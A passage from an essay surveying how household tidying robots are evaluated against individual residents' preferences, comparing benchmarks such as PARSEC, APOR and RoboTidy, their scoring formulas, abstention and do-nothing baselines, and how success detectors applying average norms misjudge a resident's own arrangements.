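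NeatNet learns coordinates in particular scenes. It could arrange the second abstract scene only because the training users had arranged both, so many people would have to arrange a new kitchen before NeatNet could. On Ramachandruni and Chernova's benchmark, NeatNet and Abdo's method both reached a placement accuracy of 0.28, compared with 0.59 for the best method. They attribute NeatNet's poor result to the small amount of data per environment, and the weakness of Abdo's method to its reliance on similarities between pairs, which misses the wider context of a room.

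Language models have an advantage here because they can read a description of any furniture. Han and colleagues trained their planner in one home and tested it in another with different rooms and receptacles. In Home 1, the planner trained in Home 2 scored 17.0%, compared with 29.6% for the one trained in Home 1. In Home 3, the planner trained in Home 4 scored 42.4%, compared with 43.3% for the one trained in Home 3. Both planners tested in a new home scored well above the untrained planner. But the same annotators labeled all four homes, so the planner carried an average norm from one home to the next. To test whether one person's preferences also transfer, researchers would need to know how that person arranges two different homes.

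## Scoring a room against one person's own arrangements

To check a robot's work against one person's habits, researchers need several arrangements by that person. PARSEC, a 2025 benchmark by Ramachandruni and Chernova, has six from each of 72 people. A robot program can learn from five of a person's arrangements, and researchers can then compare its work with the sixth. The 44% mentioned earlier for TidyBot on real people's arrangements comes from this benchmark.

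### Six arrangements per person

Ramachandruni and Chernova hired 75 online workers and dropped three who failed attention checks. Each worker got one of 15 environments, such as a particular fridge, and arranged six different sets of objects in it. The environments cover five household jobs: stocking a pantry or a fridge, and arranging a bathroom cabinet, a bedroom dresser or a display shelf. The dataset has 432 arrangements and 93 kinds of object.

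Each set mixed objects that suit the environment with random household objects, and workers placed only the ones they considered relevant. The tests leave out the objects a worker rejected, so they don't measure whether a robot would have rejected them too.

A test works like this:

1. One of the person's arrangements becomes the ground truth, and the other five become the history.
2. The benchmark takes some or all of the objects out of the ground-truth arrangement.
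3. The program sees the history and whatever is still in place, and chooses a surface for each removed object.

Each of the six arrangements serves in turn as the ground truth. Removing different objects each time yields about 110,000 examples, and the main evaluation uses 3,507 of them. Programs receive the objects and surfaces as text, such as "top-right shelf", so PARSEC tests prediction rather than success detection.

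The workers weren't arranging their own fridges and never had to cook from them. They stand in for residents, but at least each history and its ground truth come from the same person.

### Edit distance, grouping errors and accuracy

Suppose a resident keeps the mugs and glasses on the left shelf and the tea and coffee on the right. Two robots each start with empty shelves and put all four items away. Robot A groups the items correctly but swaps the shelves, while Robot B puts only the tea on the wrong shelf.

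| Object | Resident | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | Left | Right | Left |
| Glasses | Left | Right | Left |
| Tea | Right | Left | Left |
| Coffee | Right | Left | Right |

PARSEC has three scores. In the formulas, *a*(*o*) is the surface where the robot put object *o*, *a*\*(*o*) is the surface where the resident had it, *O* is the set of all objects in the scene, and *U* is the set of objects the robot had to place.

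| Score | Formula | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement accuracy | (1/\|*U*\|) ∑ over *o* in *U* of 1[*a*(*o*) = *a*\*(*o*)] | 0 | 0.75 |
| Scene Edit Distance | ∑ over *o* in *O* of 1[*a*(*o*) ≠ *a*\*(*o*)] | 4 | 1 |
| Incorrectly Grouped Objects | min over *π* of ∑ over *o* in *O* of 1[*π*(*a*(*o*)) ≠ *a*\*(*o*)] | 0 | 1 |

Scene Edit Distance is the number of objects someone would have to move to turn the robot's arrangement into the resident's. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (*ConSOR*, 2023) adapted it from a standard way of comparing two texts by counting the changes that turn one into the other. If the robot doesn't move the objects already in place, the distance is the number of objects it had to place multiplied by its error rate.

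Incorrectly Grouped Objects ignores which surface each group is on. The *π* in the formula stands for any way of swapping the surfaces' names, and the score uses whichever swap leaves the fewest errors. For Robot A, calling the left shelf "right" and the right shelf "left" removes all four errors.

Robot A has the worst possible accuracy and a perfect grouping score. Whether the resident would mind depends on the shelves. If the shelves are identical and side by side, the resident may hardly notice. But if only the left shelf is within reach, Robot A has put every mug out of reach, and Robot B's single mistake is a much smaller problem. Both scores are the same in either case because neither includes the reason for the resident's choice.

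Ramachandruni and Chernova found that programs made fewer grouping errors than placement errors when the furniture was nearly empty, and concluded that the programs were better at grouping objects than at choosing surfaces. The formula partly guarantees this result, because one possible *π* leaves the names as they are, so the grouping score can never exceed the edit distance. Only the size of the gap between the two scores is evidence about the programs.

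The gap between the edit distance and the grouping score closed when eight or more objects were already in place. Suppose the left shelf already holds six mugs and the right shelf six tins of tea, and the robot puts a new mug on the right and a new tin on the left. The edit distance is 2. Swapping the shelves' names would fix those two objects but put the other twelve in the wrong place, so the grouping score is also 2.

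### How well programs predict the sixth arrangement

The table shows placement accuracy for three kinds of furniture: identical shelves stacked in one column, identical shelves in a grid, and furniture with more than one type of surface.

| Method | What it knows about the person | One column | Grid | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO (2026) | History and current scene | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
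| ContextSortLM | History and current scene | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | History and current scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot-Random | One past arrangement | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | Current scene | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | History | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

ContextSortLM is Ramachandruni and Chernova's own method. APRICOT-NonInteractive is a version of APRICOT that writes one description of the resident's preferences from all five past arrangements, without asking the resident any questions. The collaborative filtering method is by Abdo and colleagues. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* later introduced APOLLO, which combines a small model of the resident with a language model that it uses when it is uncertain.

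The three best methods use both the history and the current scene, since each supplies information the other lacks. For example, the history might show that someone keeps all their mugs together but moves them between the left and right shelves, and a mug already on the right shows which shelf they are using this time.

ContextSortLM, APRICOT-NonInteractive and TidyBot-Random all ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model might do better, so 0.59 isn't a good estimate of what language models can do today. But the small model inside APOLLO also reached 0.59 without a language model, and it was trained only on the same person's five past arrangements. So general knowledge about objects, at least as GPT-4 had it in 2023, gave no overall advantage over a simple record of what the person had done.

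The table has no row for a program that ignores the person and puts things where people usually put them, so we can't tell how much of the 0.59 comes from knowing the person and how much comes from general knowledge, such as that vegetables go in the vegetable drawer. TidyBot's benchmark did include a program like this, which scored 45.6%.

The two methods at the bottom had done well on most of an earlier test. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova had generated scenes from four fixed rules, such as grouping objects by type or putting one of everything in each container. ConSOR, which infers the rule from the objects already in place, got 98% to 100% of scenes entirely right for every rule. Collaborative filtering got 89% to 93% for three of the rules. It failed every scene for the one-of-everything rule because similarities between pairs of objects can't express that rule.

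Those figures are for whole scenes arranged without a single error, which is much harder than placing individual objects correctly. On PARSEC, the same two methods placed fewer than a third of the objects correctly. The rule-made tests were also easier because ConSOR's test scenes followed the same four rules as its 7,920 training scenes, and researchers told the collaborative filtering method which rule applied. But even in environments it had trained on, ConSOR placed only 37% of objects correctly for new people. Near-perfect scores on invented residents are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work for real people.

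### TidyBot's fall from 91% to 44%

TidyBot placed 91.2% of new objects correctly on its own benchmark and 44% on PARSEC. Some of the drop surely comes from moving from invented preferences to real ones, but several other things changed too.

TidyBot's benchmark provides two examples for every receptacle, chosen to illustrate a rule. On PARSEC, TidyBot had to write its rules from one arrangement, picked at random from the five in the history. If the person had left the bottom shelf empty in that arrangement, the rules would not cover it. The other language-model methods learned from all five arrangements, so part of their lead comes from having more information.

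TidyBot also ignores the objects already in place. This doesn't lower its score on its own benchmark, where every test consists of examples and new objects, but on PARSEC the current scene often contains the best clue. TidyBot's benchmark also has only two to five receptacles to choose from, usually with different names. PARSEC includes grids of identical shelves, where a program can identify a person's groups correctly and still pick the wrong shelf. TidyBot did worse on the grids than on single columns.

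The change of language model should have helped TidyBot, because GPT-4 is newer than the text-davinci-003 that Wu and colleagues used. But it didn't make up for the harder conditions.

The standard of correctness also changed from TidyBot to PARSEC. A TidyBot scenario follows a rule, so its answers are the same however often someone writes them down, whereas a PARSEC answer is what one person happened to do on one occasion.

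### When one arrangement is the only right answer

People don't put everything in the same place each time, and they often don't mind which of several places an object ends up in. A score that accepts only one arrangement therefore rejects others the resident would be happy with.

In the study by Fashae and colleagues, the planner lost a point for putting participant P23's magazine on the side table, because P23 had put it on the coffee table. Yet when Fashae and colleagues explain why living rooms are hard to predict, they say that a magazine could equally well be on a coffee table, a side table or a shelf. The planner loses the point whether or not P23 strongly preferred the coffee table.

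A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose Ana puts the honey on the top shelf 60% of the time and on the bottom shelf 40% of the time, and is equally happy with both. Three things follow:

- The best a robot can do is to always choose the top shelf. Its placement accuracy will be 60%, though Ana accepts all its placements.
- If we compare two of Ana's own arrangements, the honey is in the same place with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Scored against her own earlier arrangement, Ana would fail 48% of the time.
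- If ten objects behave like the honey, independently of each other, two of her arrangements match completely with probability 0.52¹⁰, or about once in 700 tries.

A success detector that compared Ana's kitchen with a photo from last week would report failure almost every day, even if nobody but Ana had touched anything.

More generally, suppose a resident puts an object in each place with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The highest accuracy a robot can reach is the largest of these, *p*max. As in the earlier comparison between different people, the probability that two of the resident's arrangements agree is *r* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, and it limits the robot's accuracy from both sides:

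*r* ≤ *p*max ≤ √*r*.

If residents agreed with themselves on 60% of objects, for instance, a perfect predictor would score between 60% and 77%. A robot that sees a half-finished shelf can do somewhat better, because the shelf gives clues about what the resident is doing this time. But unless those clues determine every placement, the best possible score stays below 100%, and that gap comes from the resident's inconsistency rather than the robot's mistakes.

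The grouping score solves part of this problem. It doesn't penalize someone for moving all their mugs from the left shelf to the right, but it does penalize them for keeping the honey with the tea one week and with the oats the next. It also doesn't penalize swaps that a resident would hate, and Robot A's might be one of these.

### Storing several valid places

ContextSortLM deals with flexible residents by remembering more than one place for an object. It has three steps:

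1. A language model writes rules for each of the five past arrangements separately, much as TidyBot does for one.
2. A second request merges these rules into a structured record. Simply joining them would produce contradictions, such as peanut butter going on both the top and the bottom shelf. The record instead keeps both places as valid, and gives priority to which objects belong together.
3. The model receives the record and the current scene, written as a list of pick-and-place commands, and completes the list for the new objects.

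The comparison with APRICOT-NonInteractive gives some idea of how much the record helps. Both methods use the same language model, history and current scene, but APRICOT-NonInteractive summarizes the history as a single piece of text. ContextSortLM scored 0.59 and APRICOT-NonInteractive 0.53, and the difference was largest for furniture with mixed surfaces. Ramachandruni and Chernova suggest that the text descriptions generalized too much and led the program to put similar things on the same surface. The methods' prompts also differ in other ways, so the record may not explain the whole difference in scores.

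ContextSortLM allows for several valid places, but PARSEC's scores do not. The record improves the program's guesses without making the score fairer. If the record lists both shelves for the peanut butter and the program picks the one the person didn't use this time, the program still loses the point.

A success detector could use such a record by accepting an object in any of the listed places. The record would be an estimate of *P*(*o*), the set of receptacles this resident accepts for the object. This method would produce fewer false failures than a comparison with a single arrangement, but it could still reject a place the resident accepts or accept one the resident doesn't.

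The detector could reject places that the resident would accept but hasn't used lately. If someone keeps the honey on a particular shelf one time in five, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of five arrangements will show it there, and the detector would then reject that shelf. It could also accept places that the resident used only by accident. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that ContextSortLM is sensitive to such accidents, and give the example of a coffee mug left in the fridge. A detector that learned from this would report a false success the next time a robot put a mug there.

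The record also works less well on full shelves. ContextSortLM's errors varied a lot when many objects were already in place, because it relied too heavily on the record and sometimes grouped things that didn't belong together. ConSOR, which uses only the current scene, did relatively well in these cases, with about as few errors as TidyBot-Random.

### RoboTidy's lists of acceptable containers

Another remedy is to change the score. *RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 500 realistic simulated household scenes. Each object has a primary container and, where other options are reasonable, a ranked list of alternatives. The score for a scene is the share of objects that the program assigns to either their primary container or one of the alternatives.

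This score gives a program the same credit for the last container on the ranked list as for the first, whereas Housekeep's Rearrange Quality gives more credit for places that annotators ranked higher.

A second score also requires the robot to finish the physical action, so it counts both planning and execution failures. In a trial with 12 real objects and three containers, the best version of the robot completed its actions for eight objects but put only seven in an acceptable container. A detector that checked only for completed actions would have counted all eight as successes.

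The planner in the magazine example would have passed if several containers had been accepted. But Sun and colleagues, not residents, wrote the lists of accepted containers, using four criteria: the object's function, its visible attributes (such as material), safety and hygiene. Sharp tools, for example, should go in a closed container. A resident who keeps knives on a magnetic strip by the stove would fail that standard, as would a robot that put them back there.

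Sun and colleagues introduce the lists to account for diverse tidying preferences. But accepting several places doesn't help when residents want different ones, as with Ana's and Ben's pills.

The results suggest that the lists mostly reflect general knowledge. Sun and colleagues tested each method with and without example placements from the same scene:

| Method | Without examples | With examples |
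|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' method | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| TidyBot | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| CLIP | 81.9% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa | 75.1% | 80.6% |

A program that knew nothing about anyone's preferences got 92.7% right, and the examples added only about two points, no more than the variation between runs. TidyBot got worse with the examples, mainly because of a large drop in bedrooms, whereas on its own benchmark accuracy doubled once the system had summarized them. If examples of what someone wants make so little difference here, this benchmark can't be measuring much that is specific to that person. Model size also made little difference in a separate comparison without examples, where the smallest version of the language model scored 92.6% and the largest 94.0%.

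Housekeep collected ten opinions for each combination of object and room. RoboTidy's lists come from a single research team, so they are an average norm from a much smaller sample. The list format itself is fine. If Ana wrote the list for her own home, with the counter as the first choice for her pills and the nightstand as an acceptable second, it would describe her preferences better than one past arrangement could, though it would take her a long time to write one for everything she owns.

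### What 108 strangers thought

Ramachandruni and Chernova also had people judge the results. They picked 36 cases in which four methods had produced four different arrangements, and assigned three raters to each, 108 in total. The raters studied the person's past arrangements and wrote a short summary of them. They then ranked the four results, without knowing which method had produced each, and said which ones, if any, perfectly matched the person's preferences.

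The table shows the share of raters who saw a perfect match:

| Furniture | ContextSortLM | APRICOT-NonInteractive | TidyBot-Random | ConSOR | None of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 40.5% | 45.2% | 21.4% | 26.2% | 16.7% |
| Grid | 37.8% | 43.2% | 27.0% | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| Mixed | 60.7% | 7.1% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 3.6% |

For the grids, 27.0% of raters thought that none of the four methods had matched the person's preferences. This was probably ten of 37 raters, since the percentages fit groups of 42, 37 and 28. Some raters who chose "none" wrote that the preferences were unclear to them, so they may have been unable to tell whether any method matched.

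The raters often judged arrangements more generously than placement accuracy would suggest. ContextSortLM's accuracy for mixed surfaces was 0.65. If it had four objects to place and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in only about 18% of cases (0.65⁴). But 60.7% of raters called its arrangements a perfect match. The comparison is rough, because the number of objects varied and the 36 cases were not a random sample. It still suggests that many arrangements look fine to someone who has studied the person's habits but fail an exact comparison.

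Accuracy also did not reliably predict which method the raters would favour. APRICOT-NonInteractive had lower accuracy than ContextSortLM for both kinds of identical shelves, yet more raters called its arrangements a perfect match. For mixed surfaces, its accuracy was 0.56, but almost none of the raters approved of its arrangements, perhaps because a pile of similar things on one surface looks wrong at a glance even if most belong there.

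Few differences in the rankings were statistically significant. Ramachandruni and Chernova single out raters' preference for ContextSortLM over TidyBot-Random for single columns and over APRICOT-NonInteractive for mixed surfaces. They found no significant differences for the grids. They conclude from this that people tolerate reasonable variation in where things go. This may be true, but a few dozen raters for each type of furniture is a small sample, especially after correcting for multiple comparisons. Raters who couldn't work out what the person wanted would also have produced rankings without clear differences.

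The larger problem is that the judges were strangers. None of them had made the arrangements they were judging from, and they didn't see the person's actual sixth arrangement. Like the 40 people who judged TidyBot's placements, they did the same task as the programs, inferring a preference from a history. They tolerated most changes but objected when irrelevant things took up easily reached surfaces or places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer in a fridge. Those objections are sensible, but they sound more like general ideas about fridges than knowledge of this person's fridge. A resident who keeps beer in the vegetable drawer would presumably not object to finding it there.

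### How often residents agree with themselves

To judge an accuracy of 61%, we would need to know *r*, the rate at which residents agree with their own earlier arrangements. If *r* were 0.4, the best possible accuracy without clues from the current scene would be at most 63%, so APOLLO could improve only slightly. If *r* were 0.9, the best possible accuracy would be at least 90%, and most of APOLLO's errors would be avoidable. There seems to be no published measurement of *r* for household objects, although several studies come close to measuring it.

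The fridge comparison by Ramachandruni and Chernova, described earlier, found real people less consistent than invented ones. But it used WordNet to measure how similar the objects were in meaning, not how often the same object went to the same shelf. The six arrangements also contained different sets of objects, so they were not meant as repeats. The study doesn't describe any gap of days or weeks between them, so they may show little about how habits vary over time.

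Fashae and colleagues had each participant arrange each room twice, but they didn't calculate how similar each person's two arrangements were. Their data could probably provide a first estimate, but it would be biased because the second task started from an existing layout. Participants who left something where they found it would look more or less consistent than they really are, depending on the layout.

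Li and colleagues collected ratings of how fixed an object's place is. These ratings address the right question, but they record people's impressions of their own habits. Someone who believes their keys always go in the bowl may still spend ten minutes a week looking for them. Li and colleagues explain that following residents' belongings over time is invasive and hard to do at scale, and they say long-term studies in homes are still needed.

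Kapelyukh and Johns provide the closest thing to a measurement from people judging their own work. Their eight test users rated a copy of their own earlier arrangement at 8.51 out of 10 on average over all four scenes, but only 7.50 for one of the abstract scenes. These ratings don't show whether people would repeat an arrangement, since someone may give last week's table a 9 and still lay it differently today.

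Researchers could probably get a rough value of *r* from PARSEC. APOLLO's small model starts with no knowledge of what any object is, so it can learn little about objects that never appeared in the person's history. Its accuracy of 0.59 therefore suggests that many objects appeared in several of the same person's sets. Researchers could check how often the person put each of these objects on the same surface. A better study would have people put the same groceries into their own cupboards twice, several weeks apart, and then ask them whether each moved object's earlier place would still be fine. The two arrangements would show how often residents repeat themselves, and the answers would show how often an exact comparison would report a false failure.

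## Objects the resident wants left alone

PARSEC's tests leave out the objects a person rejected, and TidyBot's benchmark has a receptacle for every object. A robot in a real home also has to decide what not to put away. A robot that knew the right shelf for every book and mug could still upset a resident by packing up a half-finished jigsaw. A standard for tidying therefore has to cover which objects to leave alone as well as where the others go.

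Abstention means deciding not to place an object because the resident wants it left alone. In the earlier notation, *a*(*o*) can then also be UNPLACED. For such an object, *P*(*o*) contains UNPLACED instead of a receptacle.

### Clutter and display

Most people would see that a robot cleaning a desk should neither take apart nor put away an elaborate Lego sports car that someone has built there. The example comes from *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* by Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023), who collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 messy surfaces. For each object, a language model wrote five possible states, each with a matching action. For instance, a clean, empty cup could stay where it was, while a cup with dried residue needed washing. Five annotators picked the best option, and the majority's choice became the correct answer.

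The annotators agreed only 67% of the time on average, so this average norm is an unreliable guide to what any one person wants. Kwon and colleagues took eight questions that a human test-taker and their own program had got wrong in the same way, and added information about preferences. They report that accuracy improved by 86% on average. The sample is small, and choosing questions that both had failed favoured an improvement, but the result suggests that some of the "wrong" answers reflected different preferences.

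Calling an object "clutter" implies a judgment that its owner may not share. Clarke (2019), in *Can Occupational Therapy Address the Occupational Implications of Hoarding?*, points out that psychologists and British public health law use the word for things nobody needs, while the people who own those things call them valuable and meaningful. Hoarding is an extreme case, and it can stop people from cooking in their kitchens or sleeping in their beds, but people can disagree in the same way about a row of shells on a windowsill. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership and emotional value among the things a household robot needs to know about a person's belongings, and a photograph of the shells shows neither.

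Success detectors can easily get these cases wrong. If the robot packs the Lego car into a toy box, a detector that uses only the final picture will report a false success because the desk is clear. To catch the mistake, it would need a picture from before the robot started and information that the resident wanted the car left out. If the robot rightly leaves the car alone, the same detector may report a false failure because there is a toy on the desk.

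### An option to leave things unplaced

Collin and Ayub's *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* introduces APOR, a benchmark in which a program can choose UNPLACED for an object instead of a surface. A language model simulates 30 residents, three for each of ten profiles, and arranges up to 20 objects at a time in rooms with three to six pieces of furniture. About half of the objects suit the room, and the rest come from a catalogue of 581 household objects.

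Each resident arranges each of five rooms six times. As in PARSEC, a program sees five of the arrangements and has to predict the sixth. Some or all of the objects start in an unplaced pile, and for each one the program chooses a surface or leaves it in the pile. Collin and Ayub report three accuracies:

- placing, the share of objects put on the right surface, among those the resident placed somewhere
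- abstaining, the share of objects left in the pile, among those the resident left unplaced
- combined, the share of correct decisions among all objects in the pile.

If *u* is the share of objects in the pile that should stay there, then for any single scene

combined = (1 − *u*) × placing + *u* × abstaining.

UNPLACED means that the object doesn't belong on any of the furniture in this room, perhaps because it belongs in another one, which isn't quite the same as "leave it where it is". APOR would treat the Lego car on the desk as already placed. Residents with the Cluttercore profile, who like as much as possible on show, leave only 3% of the objects in the pile, because putting something on display counts as placing it. Some test scenes include objects on the wrong surface to see whether they mislead the program, but the program can't move them and gets no score for spotting them. So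 a perfect result on APOR wouldn't show that a robot can tell the Lego car from clutter.

### When APOLLO asks a language model

Collin and Ayub also tested APOLLO on APOR. Its small model of the resident learns a list of 32 numbers for each object and each surface, and scores every pairing of object *o* with surface *s*:

score(*o*, *s*) = *e*(*o*) · *v*(*s*) + *b*(*s*).

Here *e*(*o*) is the object's list. The surface's list, *v*(*s*), also depends on what is on that surface now and, to a varying degree, on the rest of the room. The number *b*(*s*) allows some surfaces to score higher whatever the object is. UNPLACED gets a score like any other surface, and the model turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

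APOLLO then subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. If the difference is at least 0.05, it uses the small model's choice. Otherwise it passes the object to a language model, using the prompts from Ramachandruni and Chernova's ContextSortLM. For example, if the small model gives a water bottle a probability of 0.34 for UNPLACED and 0.31 for the desk, the difference is only 0.03, so the bottle goes to the language model. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.25, the bottle would stay in the pile. On APOR, 57% of objects went to the language model, compared with 23% on PARSEC, where the cut-off was 0.15.

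| Program | Placing | Abstaining | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Small model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

ContextSortLM is the best at placing objects but the worst at leaving them alone. It had the UNPLACED option too, but its designers built it to find a place for everything. The small model is the best at leaving objects alone and the worst at placing them. APOLLO places more objects correctly than the small model but is somewhat worse at leaving them alone.

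None of these results would please a resident. If three of ten objects should stay in the pile, then at the average rates ContextSortLM would put about two of the other seven in the right place and wrongly move more than two of the three. APOLLO would put slightly fewer than two in the right place and wrongly move one or two. Both would also put some of the seven on the wrong surface.

The small model's 0.56 may not reflect much judgement about individual objects. A robot that left a random 56% of objects in the pile would also score 0.56 on abstaining. Distinguishing good judgement from a general tendency to abstain requires knowing how often the model abstains on objects that the resident did place. The placing score doesn't show this, because leaving a mug in the pile and putting it on the wrong shelf count as the same error. The second is usually worse for the resident, since a mug in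 the pile is at least easy to find.

APOLLO's abstention score fell from 0.52 in rooms of medium complexity to 0.38 in the most complex third, where its combined accuracy (0.33) was no better than the small model's alone (0.34).

### A robot that touches nothing

A robot that does nothing gets every abstention right and every placement wrong, so its combined accuracy is *u*. Collin and Ayub don't report this baseline, but they give the share of objects to leave unplaced for each profile. The "do nothing" column below uses those shares to approximate the baseline.

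| Profile | How the resident organizes | Do nothing (estimate) | ContextSortLM | Small model | APOLLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusionist | Selectively | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Room | By what suits the room | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Taxonomic | Strictly by category | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Efficient | For efficiency | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Thematic | By theme | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
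| LowReach | On low and middle surfaces | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| HighReach | By height | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Ladybug | In repeated patterns | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Frequency | By how often things get used | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Cluttercore | With as much on show as possible | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Doing nothing beats ContextSortLM by about five percentage points on average, entirely because of the Exclusionist residents. Without them, both would average about 0.25. Still, a program that runs a large language model over every scene should do better than a robot that does nothing. APOLLO and the small model beat the estimated score for doing nothing on all ten profiles, but by only 0.05 for the Exclusionist residents, so a robot that moves nothing would get most of the 0.77.

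The estimate could be too low. The accuracies are averages over scenes, but the shares may be averages over objects, which give less weight to scenes with few decisions. For example, a resident might leave 3 of 20 objects unplaced. If the furniture starts empty, all 20 objects are in the pile, and a robot that does nothing gets 3 of 20 right, or 15%. If only one object is missing from its surface, the pile has four objects, and the robot gets 3 of 4 right, or 75%. The average over the two scenes is 45%, but the share over all 24 decisions is only 25%.

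The small model's results suggest such a gap. With 30% of objects to leave, its scores of 0.56 and 0.17 would combine to about 0.29, well below the reported 0.38. Another possible explanation is that the model abstains best for the residents who leave the most objects unplaced, which would also raise the combined score. Still, doing nothing could score close to APOLLO's 0.39, and only running that baseline would show whether it does.

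Tests of software agents have had the same problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. In the same benchmark's retail tasks, an agent that does nothing passes only 5 of 115, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). An idle agent's score depends on the mix of tasks, much as it depends on the resident in APOR.

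### Scores that an idle robot can't win

APOR reports placing and abstaining separately, which makes the idle robot easy to identify because it scores 0 on placing and 1 on abstaining. A plain average of the two would be worse, because it would rank the idle robot, at 0.50, above APOLLO, at 0.36.

If a benchmark needs a single number, it can subtract the baseline. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests software agents, measures how much of the gap between a trivial answer and a perfect one a program closes:

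relative gain = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

With the estimated baseline of 0.30, ContextSortLM's score falls from 0.25 to −0.07, the small model's from 0.38 to 0.11, and APOLLO's from 0.39 to 0.13.

A stricter approach gives a robot no points unless it leaves the right objects alone. *Rearrangement* proposes a "do no harm" test, such as checking that the robot hasn't moved anything unrelated to its task, and a robot that fails it scores zero. Similarly, one of the scores in *Visual Room Rearrangement* is zero if the agent moved an object it should have left alone, and otherwise is the share of misplaced objects that it fixed. An idle robot also gets zero because it fixes nothing. The condition is harsh, since a robot that correctly abstains 56% of the time would pass only about 18% of the time in a room with three objects to leave alone (0.56³), assuming independent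 errors. The test also needs a list of those objects, which for tidying has to come from the resident.

Benchmarks can also err in the other direction, by failing to penalize unnecessary moves. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a room-tidying scenario whose description says that objects already in their correct places should stay undisturbed. However, a robot earns points only for verified progress on the required subtasks. A robot that does nothing rightly earns zero, but one that finished its subtasks and also rearranged the ornaments would apparently lose no points.

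The amount of work the resident has to do may be the best measure. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, compare a home with a robot to the same home without one, so an idle robot scores zero. Their robots move objects to where a person will soon want them, and the score is the number of actions this saves the person, minus the extra ones needed to undo the robot's mistakes. In simulated homes where a language model played the person, one earlier method increased the person's actions by 160%, although it had done well on recorded data. Patel and Chernova's own method reduced them by 18%. The result depends heavily on how the simulated person reacts. With a scripted person who never put things back in protest, the earlier method reduced actions by 20%.

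### How much to leave alone in a real home

A language model invented the residents in APOR, and nobody has checked whether real people with these habits would leave the same things unplaced. Collin and Ayub say that the benchmark does not replace tests with real users. Many of the unplaced objects are probably just in the wrong room, since half of each set comes from the full catalogue.

The abstention rate is also partly a design choice. The language model left so many objects unplaced that Collin and Ayub deleted a random 60% of them, which brought the overall rate down to 17%. That is lower than the 30% above, probably because it also counts objects that start in their correct places. A rate of 17% after the deletion implies that the simulated residents originally left about a third of all objects unplaced. If the benchmark had kept them all, doing nothing would have scored even higher.

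If a benchmark counted every object in a room of a real home, a robot that did nothing would probably score even higher. Most things in a lived-in room are already where the resident wants them, and a robot has to leave those alone while it finds the few that are out of place. If 95 of 100 objects are already in the right place, an idle robot scores 95%. A robot that correctly puts away the other five but also moves ten things it should have left alone scores only 90%.

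## Judging one home by average norms

A detector that applies an average norm works from a different list of acceptable places than the resident does. Let *M*(*o*) be the set of receptacles that the majority accepts for object *o*. In Housekeep, these are the receptacles that at least six of ten annotators called correct. *P*(*o*) is still the set that the resident accepts. An object that ends up in receptacle *r* then falls into one of four cells:

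| | Resident accepts *r* | Resident rejects *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accepts *r* | Correct success | False success |
| Majority rejects *r* | False failure | Correct failure |

The places the majority accepts for an object and the places the resident accepts can overlap a lot and still produce errors, sometimes of only one kind. If the majority accepts only the cabinet for jam and the resident also accepts the fridge, the detector can only be too strict, because it treats jam in the fridge as misplaced. If the majority accepts the cabinet and the counter but the resident accepts only the cabinet, it can only be too lenient, because it misses jam left on the counter. For Ana's pills, the two sets don't overlap, so the detector is wrong about both places.

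Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If four votes were enough, *M*(*o*) would contain more places, so the detector would report fewer false failures but more false successes.

### Ana's pills over two days

Suppose the robot starts work in Ana's flat with the norm that medicine belongs in the bathroom cabinet. It moves her pills there from the kitchen counter, and the detector wrongly reports success. Ana can't find the pills at breakfast. She eventually looks in the cabinet and puts them back on the counter.

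On Tuesday, the detector reports that the kitchen is untidy because the pills are on the counter. This is a false failure, since Ana put them there on purpose. The robot moves them to the cabinet again, and the detector reports another false success. This can repeat indefinitely, because whenever Ana returns the pills to the counter, the detector reports a failure and the robot puts them back in the cabinet.

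The problem would not show up in the robot's records. After a month, they would list thirty successful pill placements in Ana's flat and none in Ben's, where the pills stayed in the cabinet. A developer who compared homes by the number of successful placements would conclude that the robot worked best for Ana.

A person who watched for a week would probably notice the pattern, but detectors usually judge one attempt at a time. Chen's RoboJev, for example, gets the instruction and frames from a single attempt, so its input doesn't include Ana moving the pills back yesterday.

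### What a perfect majority score promises one resident

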